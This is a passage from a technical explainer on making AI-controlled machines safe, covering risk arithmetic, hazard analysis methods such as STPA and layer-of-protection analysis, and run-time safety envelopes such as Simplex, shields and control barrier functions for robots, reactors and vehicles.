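The stated conditions are called the operational design domain, and may cover the type of road, the area, the speed and the traffic. Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the vehicle leaves those conditions or a part fails. A Level 3 system asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system has to handle the situation without the person taking over. In one example from the standard, a vehicle in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for assistance.

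A driving automation level describes the role the designers intended, not how well anyone performs it. According to ISO and SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver. By the same logic, a Level 4 system that repeatedly crashes is still at Level 4. The scale also leaves out automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment, even though it can brake hard without the driver's approval.

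A buyer can learn little from the levels about scope or possible harm. The standard's examples of Level 4 include vehicles on a closed campus and vehicles at high speed on a freeway. Both can work without a driver, but they can do very different amounts of damage, and other road users on the freeway may not know the vehicle is there.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the company Xspark AI and several universities, proposes a scale for how well the evidence supports a claim that a robot is safe and useful. The scale is separate from how much the robot does alone. It runs from T0, where there is no adequate evidence, to T5, where the evidence stays adequate as the system and its surroundings change. Each rating applies to one system doing particular tasks in a particular place. A narrow industrial machine could reach T4 after extensive checks, while a robot with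 a much more general model might stay at T1 or T2 because its monitoring or fallback was poor. The survey leaves numerical thresholds to each industry's standards, so a plant can't yet use the scale to approve a machine.

### How many errors become dangerous

A simple calculation shows how autonomy affects risk. Suppose a robot makes 500 decisions in a shift and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. Most wrong decisions waste time or spoil a part, but 1 in 100 is dangerous. If nobody is checking, the average number of dangerous errors per shift is

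500 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.005.

A supervisor who catches 90% of these would reduce the number from 0.005 to 0.0005. The plant could instead use a safety envelope, a set of limits on things like speed, force and position that a separate device enforces. If the envelope fails one time in 1,000 when it has to act, the number falls from 0.005 to 0.000005.

| Protection | Dangerous errors per shift that get through | Average interval, at three shifts a day |
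|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 67 days |
| A person who catches 90% | 0.0005 | 1.8 years |
| An envelope that fails once in 1,000 demands | 0.000005 | 183 years |

An error that gets past the envelope won't always injure somebody, because there may be nobody in the way. But a plant with 50 of these robots would still have one such error every 3.7 years.

On these figures, the robot working alone inside the envelope is a hundred times safer than the robot with a supervisor and no envelope, so reducing a system's autonomy is not always the best way to make it safer. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the supervisor catches 90% of errors. A real supervisor may catch far fewer, especially late in a quiet shift or when the arm moves faster than anyone can react.

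Risk depends as much on the number of decisions as on the error rate, so an error rate that is acceptable in an adviser can be far too high in a machine that acts all day. Turchin imagines a powerful AI that people consult only 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of never giving one. The robot in this example makes its thousandth decision at the end of its second shift. Turchin suggests that an ideal self-driving car would make fewer than one fatal error in a million hours, which is 3.6 billion decisions at one per second.

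### When protections fail together

The calculation assumes that the envelope is no more likely to fail when the AI makes a dangerous error than at any other time. This assumption fails if the robot and the envelope both get position readings from the same sensor. If the sensor slips by 10 cm, the robot reaches into the wrong place and the envelope does not detect the error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists shared software, communication, calibration and power as ways apparently separate parts can depend on each other.

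The effect can be very large. Let *c* be the proportion of dangerous errors whose cause also disables the envelope, and *q* the chance that the envelope fails for some other reason when it has to act. The chance that a dangerous error gets through is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*.

If *q* is 0.001 and *c* is 5%, this comes to about 0.051. The average interval between dangerous errors that get through falls from 183 years to about 3.6 years. Improving the envelope so that *q* falls to 0.0001 would hardly help, because the total would still be 0.0501. Giving the envelope its own sensor would help much more.

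The same problem applies to a supervisor. If the supervisor watches the robot through the same camera that the AI uses, glare can hide an obstacle from both of them. The supervisor would then catch fewer than 90% of the errors that glare causes, even if they caught 90% of errors overall.

Turchin's estimate for containment is also weak because it assumes that defences fail independently. He supposes that each of about 30 defences fails 90% of the time, and calculates only a 4.2% chance that they all fail, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.042. Adding defences reduces this chance only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If the 30 defences were ten groups of three, and the three in each group always failed together, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

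An envelope can also work perfectly and still let a dangerous error through, because it enforces only the limits that engineers have given it. If a robot puts a drum of acid where a drum of water should be, its speed, force and position could all be within those limits. The 1 in 1,000 figure applies only to errors that would break a limit, so the plant has to have other protection against the rest.

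### How conditions multiply with scope

The error rate of 1 in 1,000 also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. Suppose five conditions could affect a warehouse robot: a wet floor, a failed lamp, a person nearby, a heavy load and shiny packaging. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With five more such conditions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If a test of each combination takes ten minutes, the first set needs a little over five hours and the second about 171 hours, or more than four working weeks. Twenty conditions would take 20 years of testing around the clock. Thorough testing would take even longer, because one test is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, and conditions such as brightness have far more than two possible values.

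Open-ended instructions increase the number of possible cases. A robot that can move any of 20 objects to any of 15 places has 300 possible jobs. With 32 combinations of conditions for each job, there are 9,600 cases.

A system that works under each condition separately may fail when the conditions occur together. At the cooker-hood factory, backlit buttons on white hoods caused false alarms, though neither white metal nor a lit button would necessarily have caused them alone. But many combinations never occur, and others make no difference. A wet floor, for example, probably doesn't affect how a fixed camera reads a label.

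A robot can have a low average error rate but still make many mistakes in a rare combination of conditions. Suppose one combination comes up once in every 1,000 decisions. The robot gets 1 in 10 decisions wrong in that combination and 1 in 1,000 wrong the rest of the time. Its overall error rate is about 1 in 910, which is close to 1 in 1,000, even though it is a hundred times more likely to make a mistake when that combination occurs.

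Reducing the robot's scope reduces the number of combinations of conditions it has to handle. Each yes-or-no condition the plant fixes halves that number, so keeping the floor dry, the lights on and the packaging the same would reduce 1,024 combinations to 128. Some of these changes are cheap, but others reduce output because the robot has to wait whenever the conditions aren't right. The plant also needs a way to detect when a condition changes, since a rule that the floor must be dry won't protect anybody if the robot keeps driving after a spill.

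A narrow scope can also leave out information that matters for safety. A system that plans routes for pallets may have no information about fire exits, so it could block one while doing its job correctly. Engineers should therefore consider everything a system can affect, as well as the tasks they have given it.

### Four machines compared

Suppose four machines use the same vision network, and in each one it fails to detect the same important thing. The risk in each case depends on how bad the harm could be, how often people are in danger, and whether anyone or anything can recover from the error in time.

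| Machine | Severity of a mistake | Exposure of people | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection camera | Usually a faulty product, but serious for medicines or brakes | None from the camera, but possibly every user of the product | Often good, through later tests or a recall |
| Fenced robot arm | Can crush or kill | Rare, mainly during repairs and when clearing jams | Good if opening the gate stops the arm, poor for someone inside while it moves |
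| Warehouse vehicle | Can crush someone or drop a load | Frequent, mostly trained workers | Fairly good at low speed, because the vehicle can usually stop |
| Road truck | Can kill several people | Almost constant, mostly members of the public | Poor at high speed, and stopping can create another danger |

The camera is not always the safest of the four, and two plants that buy the same one could need very different protection. Missing a scratch on a cooker hood would probably lead to a complaint at worst, but missing a cracked vial could harm a patient weeks later and far from the factory, where no emergency stop would help.

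A robot arm can do far more damage than a camera, but a fence keeps people away from nearly all of the arm's mistakes. A plant can therefore use a fairly unreliable model to run the arm, provided that the gate and emergency stop don't depend on that model. The danger is greatest when a technician has to go inside the fence to free a jammed part, so the arm's accuracy in normal production is a poor measure of the risk to that technician.

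Speed and weight account for much of the difference between the two vehicles. A loaded warehouse vehicle might weigh 1,500 kg and travel at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Its kinetic energy, ½*mv²*, is about 1,700 joules. A 36-tonne truck at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) has about 11 million joules, more than 6,000 times as much.

The truck also needs much more room to stop. If both vehicles take half a second to react, and the warehouse vehicle then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second and the truck by 5, the warehouse vehicle stops in about 1.5 metres and the truck in about 75. A simple scanner that detects anything in the next two metres could therefore protect people from the warehouse vehicle even when its AI is wrong. The truck would have to detect an obstacle at 75 metres or more and distinguish it from a shadow or a bridge, which is close to the difficult job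 the AI was already doing.

A fenced robot arm can be safe even with a poor model, because a simple device can stop it. For a truck, stopping may not be enough. In one example from ISO and SAE International, a vehicle has a failure at high speed on a freeway and has to leave the traffic lanes before it stops. To do that, some part of the system must still be able to find a gap and steer into it.

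## Analysing the hazards and setting the protection required

Before a machine starts work, its engineers have to find out how it could hurt somebody and decide how reliable each protection must be. Suppose an AI is to choose temperatures for a chemical plant's batch reactor, a vessel that makes one load of a product at a time. The AI sends a target temperature, or set-point, to an ordinary controller, which opens and closes the heating and cooling valves. A bad set-point could make the reaction run out of control and burst the vessel.

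### The procedure

A hazard analysis has five steps, which engineers repeat until the remaining risk is tolerable:

1. Define the machine and its limits, including foreseeable misuse. At the reactor, someone may run a recipe that wasn't in the AI's training data, or silence an alarm that goes off too often.
2. List the hazardous events, such as a burst vessel or a toxic leak, and what could lead to each.
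3. Estimate how severe the harm would be, how often people are close enough to suffer it, and how often the event would happen without protection.
4. Assign protection to every event whose risk is too high.
5. Check that the protections don't share a part or a weakness that could disable several at once.

The first step is harder with AI, because its designers may not know everything it could do. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning, applies the usual machinery risk assessment only to AI that designers have confined to specified limits. One of its examples is a packaging robot that arranges items of different sizes on a pallet. The finished load has a fixed maximum size and weight, so the AI adds no new hazard.

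In the second step, engineers have to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and process upsets as well as normal production, as Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, explains in the firm's podcast on the process-industry standard IEC 61511. An AI trained mostly on normal batches is likely to be weakest outside normal production.

A list of obvious hazards can also include a deviation in one direction and miss the opposite one. *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes an explosion at a British dye factory in 1996. Workers had to add an acid to the reactor at between 30 and 40 °C, and had made hundreds of batches without trouble. This time the batch overheated to almost 50 °C, so they stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C and started feeding again. By the end of the feed,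 the cooling system could no longer control the temperature. Cold slows a reaction, so unreacted material can build up in the vessel and then react all at once. An analysis that listed only "set-point too high" would leave this event without protection.

Exposure, in the third step, is easy to underestimate because operators often walk over to a reactor when something is wrong with it, so they may be nearby when it is most dangerous. If people are near the reactor for one hour in ten, injuries may therefore be more than a tenth as frequent as explosions.

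The fourth step has an order of preference, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text takes from IEC 61508. Engineers first try to make the design itself safer, for instance by using a smaller batch. They then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions last. The tolerable level of risk depends partly on the country. Some governments set numerical limits on fatal accidents to people outside the plant, according to Kenexis, while the United States leaves the judgment to companies.

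### STPA and unsafe commands

Plants usually find hazardous events with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen after each deviation, such as too much flow or too little heat. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that such tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. They can miss accidents in which every part worked.

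One such accident destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that the spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the legs detected landing. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though it and the sensors had both worked as specified.

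A team using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind by examining commands. It first lists the losses and hazards it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next it asks when each command would be unsafe. Finally, it asks what could cause a person or machine to give an unsafe command, or prevent a safe one from working.

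Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies this to a computer that controls a reactor's catalyst and cooling-water valves. The table lists some of his results next to equivalents for the temperature-setting AI.

| How a command can be unsafe | Valve computer | Temperature-setting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Doesn't open the water valve while catalyst is flowing | Doesn't lower the set-point when cooling weakens |
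| It comes in the wrong situation | Closes the water valve while catalyst is flowing | Sets 25 °C during the acid feed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Opens the catalyst valve too long before the water valve | Raises the temperature before the feed has reacted |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Stops opening the water valve too soon | Keeps heating after the batch is ready |

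The team turns each unsafe command into a rule against it. Thomas's computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open, and the AI must not set a temperature below 30 °C during the feed. This method suits AI because engineers can write and enforce the second rule without understanding how the network chose 25 °C.

Finding the cause of an unsafe command is harder. Thomas (2024) divides a controller into a process model (its information about the machine's state) and an algorithm that chooses a command from that information. In the lander's software, the process model was wrong about whether the craft had landed. Engineers can look up that variable in ordinary software, but a neural network may have no single parameter that represents "the acid has finished reacting". Engineers can still check which measurements the network receives and whether those are enough to tell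 that the reaction has finished.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they cite, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, with less time and money. Thomas gives the example of a blood-gas analyser. An existing analysis listed 75 causes of accidents, while a master's student using STPA found 175, including nine scenarios that led to a serious product recall. The method's developers are the ones making these claims, and a longer list of causes doesn't prove that a plant will have fewer accidents. But finding scenarios that later caused a recall is better evidence than the number of causes found.

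STPA also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe command will happen. Analysts assume the worst case and keep a command on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. They therefore need another method to decide how reliable a plant's shutdown has to be.

### ISO 21448 and misleading conditions

ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for some situation. A camera may be working properly and still be unable to show a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, meaning one that turns a weakness in a sensor or model into dangerous behaviour.

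Engineers using this approach list the weaknesses of each sensor and model, then look for conditions that would expose them. They can improve the system, restrict where it runs, or add another source of information. Afterwards they test the known conditions and search for new ones.

The idea also applies outside vehicles. Suppose the reactor's thermometer is accurate, but an unusually thick batch mixes poorly and one side becomes much hotter than the other. The thermometer is on the cooler side, so the AI raises the set-point. A fault check on the thermometer would find nothing wrong. The plant could add a second thermometer, or stop the AI from running when the stirrer motor has to work unusually hard.

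STPA and ISO 21448 can lead to the same event from different starting points. An analyst using STPA starts with the command to raise the temperature and looks for reasons the AI might give it wrongly, while one using ISO 21448 starts with the thermometer's weakness and looks for conditions that would trigger it. A team that uses both is less likely to miss the thick batch, though neither method can guarantee a complete list. ISO 21448 therefore treats unknown hazardous conditions as a separate group, which testing and experience should make smaller.

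### How reliable the shutdown has to be

Once the team has its list, it can use layer-of-protection analysis to work out how much protection each event needs. The calculation multiplies how often something goes wrong by the chance that each protection fails.

Suppose the AI sends an unsafe set-point twice a year. An alarm tells the operator, who fails to correct the problem 1 time in 10. If the pressure then rises too far, a relief valve should open, but it fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of a burst vessel is

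2 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.002 a year,

or once in 500 years. If the company's target is 0.00001 a year, it needs another protection that fails no more often than

0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005,

or 5 times in 1,000 demands. An automatic shutdown this reliable is in the SIL 2 band. In practice, it would act after the operator and before the relief valve.

| Stage | Chance of failure | Events a year that remain |
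|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set-point | – | 2 |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |
| Automatic shutdown | 5 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

The plant shouldn't specify only "SIL 2" when it orders the shutdown, because that level covers a wide range of failure probabilities. A shutdown that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands is also SIL 2, but would leave 0.000018 events a year, nearly twice the target.

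The reliability required of the shutdown also depends on how often the AI sends unsafe set-points. If a retrained model sent eight a year, the same equipment would leave 0.00004 events a year, four times the target. If a better model sent one every two years, the shutdown could fail up to 2 times in 100 and still meet the target, so it would need only SIL 1. The plant therefore has to repeat the calculation when it replaces the model.

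Each protection must also work against the specific event it is meant to prevent. If the AI set 25 °C during the acid feed, a high-temperature alarm would not sound at first, and by the time it did, the operator might be unable to cool the batch. If one of the two unsafe set-points each year is too cold, the alarm can be counted as protection only against the other. The frequency before adding a shutdown is then 0.011 a year instead of 0.002.

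Kenexis says that anyone reading the analysis should also be able to trace each failure rate, such as the relief valve's 1 in 100, to a company standard, an outside study or the team's own judgment. IEC 61511 allows all three, so a traceable figure may still rest only on the team's judgment.

### Limits on credit for ordinary control systems

A supplier might argue that its AI is so accurate that the reactor needs no automatic shutdown. IEC 61511 leaves little room for this argument. It limits the credit a plant can give to its ordinary control system, meaning the equipment that keeps the process at its normal settings and that nobody designed as a safety system. Going through the standard clause by clause, Kenexis explains three limits:

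- The plant can't assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years.
- A protective action by the control system can reduce the estimated risk by no more than a factor of 10.
- If the control system caused the event, the plant can count only one protection that runs through that system. If something else caused it, the plant can count two.

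An AI that chooses set-points does the work of an ordinary control system, so it makes sense to apply the same limits to it. Even if the supplier claimed one unsafe set-point in 100 years, the plant would still have to assume one in 11 years, or about 0.09 a year. With the alarm and relief valve, this leaves about 0.00009 burst vessels a year, which is nine times the target, so the reactor needs another layer of protection however accurate the AI is.

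A second AI that monitors the first wouldn't help much. If it runs on the ordinary control system, it can be credited with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most. The operator's alarm probably runs through that system too, and since the first AI caused the problem, either the second AI or the alarm can be counted, but not both.

The alarm can be credited with its factor of 10 only if it is sufficiently independent of the AI. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two functions may share the control system's central processor, but need separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices such as valves. He has found that two protections sharing only the processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000. An alarm that shares the AI's thermometer should get no credit, which raises the frequency before the shutdown from 0.002 to 0.02 a year.

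A spare computer running the same AI doesn't count as an independent protection. Many control systems have a standby computer that takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed. An AI that sends a plausible but dangerous set-point looks as if it is working, so the standby doesn't take over.

The process itself can also make protections fail together. According to Kenexis, material that plugs a relief valve may also plug the shutdown system's sensors. Suppose a sticky deposit disables both once in 1,000 demands. The vessel would then burst about 0.0002 times a year, some 20 times the target frequency, even though the valve and the shutdown system each met their own requirement.

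Engineers often complain about the limit of once in 11 years. Marszal agrees that it is pessimistic, since at that rate a plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, more than most plants have. He still defends it because operators can switch a loop to manual and staff can change its settings, often without a formal review. The limit may be harsh for a temperature controller that has worked for decades, but it seems reasonable for an AI that a supplier may retrain every few months.

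A plant can claim a lower failure rate if it designs and maintains the controller as a safety system with a safety integrity level (SIL). If the controller is a neural network, the plant has to show that the network meets a standard written for other kinds of software.

### What the plant has to show about the AI

An AI can perform a safety function itself, or it can run equipment that a non-AI safety function protects. At the motor-soldering cell, a learned network detects people so that the robot slows down, and failing to detect someone could lead directly to an injury. Errors by the reactor AI are less dangerous because a conventional shutdown can stop the process when the AI is wrong.

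Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides these roles into usage levels. An example of Level C in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, which fits the reactor.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that detects people and slows a robot |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, where it can't make decisions automatically | A model that reports wear in a shutdown valve |
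| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A tool for writing shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can't decide automatically | A tool for designing a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The reactor AI |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A label-checking camera on a separate computer |

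The clause also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. A linear formula whose coefficients they chose themselves would usually qualify. Class II technology needs extra methods beyond those standards, and engineers can identify them. For Class III technology, nobody knows of methods that would be sufficient. One AI system can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

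The level and the class together determine what the plant has to show.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Compliance with existing standards | Compliance with existing standards where they apply, plus extra evidence about the AI | No known way to show enough risk reduction |
| D | Compliance with existing standards | Compliance with existing standards | Compliance with existing standards |

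For a Class II model, the extra evidence covers data collection, training and the model's outputs. Engineers decide which properties matter at each stage, how to check them and what result is good enough. For the reactor, they might require training data from reactor start-ups and from batches with weak cooling, and then check that the model's set-points stay within range when a thermometer drifts.

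The scheme is only an example in a technical report, and it has no numerical test for separating Class II from Class III, so a supplier and an assessor could easily disagree about the same network. A fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, might settle some of these disagreements, but *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) described it as work in progress.

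At Level C, the reactor AI can learn only during development, so the plant couldn't let it keep adjusting itself as new batches came through. The estimate of two unsafe set-points a year would also need evidence, and if the network is Class III, there is no recognised way to provide it. The plant could use a simpler model, or put a separate, conventional device between the AI and the temperature controller to block unsafe set-points. If the device is separate enough from the AI, the AI could move to Level D. The reactor calculation would then start with how often the device fails, which engineers already have methods for estimating.

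## Keeping the AI's actions inside safe limits

The conventional device that blocks unsafe set-points for the reactor AI is one way to enforce a safety envelope. Similar devices can check every command before it reaches a machine's motors or valves. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to verify such a device again when they change the AI. The engineers would still have to repeat the layer-of-protection analysis.

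The device has to intervene before the machine reaches a limit, while a safe outcome is still possible. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a car travelling at 160 km/h is 60 cm from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or computer could stop it in time.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, combines the AI with a simpler fallback controller and a monitor that switches control of the machine between them. Engineers verify the fallback and the monitor before use, but not the AI. Simplex was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to systems made of many parts.

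Suppose the warehouse vehicle described earlier is travelling at 1.5 metres per second towards a shelf. Its fallback applies the brakes fully, which slows it by 1.5 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as keeping the same speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be a tenth of a second later.
3. The monitor calculates whether full braking from that point would still stop the vehicle before the shelf.
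4. If it would, the monitor passes on the AI's command. If not, the fallback brakes immediately.

Stopping from this speed takes 0.75 metres. If the shelf is 0.95 metres away, keeping the same speed for one more step would leave 0.80 metres, so the monitor allows it. Another step at that speed would leave only 0.65 metres, so the fallback brakes at 0.80 metres and the vehicle stops 5 cm from the shelf. A real design would need a larger buffer, because brakes take time to respond.

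*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and calls an admissible state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there. A common shortcut is to hand control to the fallback slightly before the edge of the recoverable region. The margin is the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If a reactor can't warm by more than 0.2 °C per second and the monitor checks every five seconds, the fallback should take control 1 °C before the edge.

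Engineers can map the recoverable region in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback's response at every step. Mapping leaves less to calculate during operation, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can become impractical for complex machines. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

Designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the fallback stays in control forever. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that returns control once the system is safe and stable. If control returns too soon, the AI may repeat its mistake and the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out its parts. Phan and colleagues also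 retrain the AI after it triggers the fallback. Retraining could make later interventions rarer, but it conflicts with the technical report's condition that an AI in the reactor's role learn only during development.

The US Air Force already uses a system of this kind on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot in place of the AI. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that pilots already know, so the system could be verified in advance more easily than one that generates a new escape each time.

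### Shields that block forbidden actions

A shield restricts an AI to the safe actions on a list of possible ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the AI only the safe actions to choose from. The other lets the AI choose any action and replaces its choice only if that choice is unsafe. For example, if a water tank must never overflow, the shield would stop the AI from opening the inlet when the tank is nearly full.

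A shield can protect the machine during training as well as afterwards. An AI that learns by trial and error will otherwise try dangerous actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates software that computes a shield once, before training starts. In one small simulated world, the AI has to cross slippery ground without falling into lava. The software calculates the risk of ending up in the lava, and the user chooses how much risk the shield permits. In another world, the shield guards against the worst move an opponent could make, so the AI can learn its task without also having to learn how to escape.

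Both versions need a model of what each action could lead to. A tank with 100 possible water levels and a valve that is either open or closed has only 200 states. A robot arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has a trillion states before counting speeds. Shields therefore suit simple choices, such as whether a vehicle may enter an aisle, better than the detailed movement of an arm.

### Control barrier functions

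A control barrier function measures how much safety margin a machine has left. Engineers write it as *h*, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*.

The left side is how fast the margin is changing, and *γ* is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition lets a large margin shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. A machine that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there, as long as the model is correct and the machine can always carry out at least one permitted command.

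For the vehicle and shelf, let *d* be the distance in metres, *v* the speed towards the shelf and *b* the strongest braking. The vehicle needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, so a suitable margin is

*h* = 2*bd* − *v*².

If *u* is the acceleration, the margin changes at a rate of −2*v*(*b* + *u*). Putting this into the barrier condition gives a limit on acceleration while the vehicle is moving forward:

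*u* ≤ −*b* + *γh*/2*v*.

The table uses the same speed and braking as before, with *γ* set to 1 per second. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Distance to shelf | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 6.75 | 0.75 m/s² |
| 2.25 m | 4.50 | 0 |
| 1.50 m | 2.25 | −0.75 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² |

If the AI commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at 2.25 metres, the filter changes it to zero, but it would leave a command to brake at 1 m/s² unchanged. Simplex would leave the AI in control until about 0.75 metres and then brake fully. Setting *γ* to 2 would make the filter behave more like Simplex, because the vehicle could keep its speed until 1.50 metres and would then have to brake harder.

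When a machine has several controls, such as steering and speed, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the AI's command. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes applications from car safety systems to a robot walking on stepping stones.

| Method | What replaces an unsafe command | What engineers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback's command | A fallback and a test of whether it can still recover |
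| Shield | An action known to be safe | A model of the states and what each action leads to |
| Barrier filter | The closest permitted command | A formula for the margin and a model of the machine's motion |

When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar vehicle, the barrier filters intervened more smoothly than Simplex but kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit. But Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026) show in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* that switching a filter on and off can make a machine unstable even if it would be stable with the filter always on or always off. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines filtered systems that settle in the wrong place or repeat the same movement endlessly. For example, if a vehicle's AI steers straight for a pallet behind a pillar, the vehicle might stop safely in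 front of the pillar and never reach the pallet.

Companies often avoid safety filters for fear of disturbing controls that already work, according to *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024). The paper proposes a filter that never changes a command while the machine is within its normal operating range. A plant could therefore add the filter without retuning its existing controller, but engineers would have to satisfy more conditions when designing the filter.

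### Fences, distance and force around robots

Unlike a shelf, a person can walk towards a robot. The main international standard for protecting people from industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the cell around it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union formally recognised both parts on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the EU machinery law's requirements on the matters they cover.

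The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened. By default, this protective stop has to reach SIL 2 or performance level d, a rough equivalent on another machinery scale. So does the function that keeps a robot at reduced speed, which must not exceed 250 mm per second. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

Some robots work without a fence. An operator may guide the arm by hand, or the robot may keep its distance from people or limit how hard it can hit them. ISO calls keeping a distance speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to stop before somebody can reach it, so the minimum distance includes:

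- how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes;
- how far the robot moves before it starts braking;
- how far the robot moves while braking;
- allowances for measurement errors and for a hand or arm reaching past the sensor's detection point.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, during which it moves another 0.15 metres. The allowances come to 0.3 metres. The minimum distance is then

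1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 metres.

If the system that detects people takes half a second longer, both the person and the robot keep moving in the meantime:

1.6 × (0.6 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 2.49 metres.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a safety check can make a correct decision useless by delaying it. A large vision network could cause enough delay to increase the area that has to be clear around a single point on the robot from about 4.4 to 19.5 square metres. A plant should therefore measure the whole delay, from the moment somebody steps forward to the moment the brakes engage, and not only the network's running time.

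Slowing the robot also reduces the minimum distance. At 250 mm per second with equally strong brakes, the robot would stop in 0.075 seconds, and the distance would fall from 1.19 to about 0.61 metres. Most of this reduction comes from the shorter braking time, which gives the person less time to walk closer.

A robot with power and force limiting may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. IBF Solutions explains that the standard sets separate limits for force and pressure. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same push through a half-square-centimetre edge exerts 200. The standard also distinguishes contact that pushes an arm aside from contact that traps a hand against something, because a trapped person can't move away.

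These limits are harder to apply when an AI chooses what to pick up and where to move it. A padded gripper may be safe when empty but dangerous when it holds a sharp-edged metal sheet. The AI may also take an unexpected path and trap somebody against a table that was left out of the tests. The plant can restrict the objects and the working area, or test the most dangerous combination of object and path that the AI could choose.

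The revised Part 1 of ISO 10218 puts very weak robots in a separate class with less strict requirements for their controls. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the US standards institute, lists a new test for the maximum force such a robot can exert. The class depends on the machine, so a stronger robot doesn't qualify even if its AI usually moves it gently.

Part 2 (ISO, 2025) does not cover hazards from the movement of a robot arm mounted on a mobile platform, from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, or from allowing the public into the area. A warehouse vehicle carrying an arm could therefore run someone over even if the arm met every requirement in Part 2.

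### Cooling data centres and controlling a distillation column

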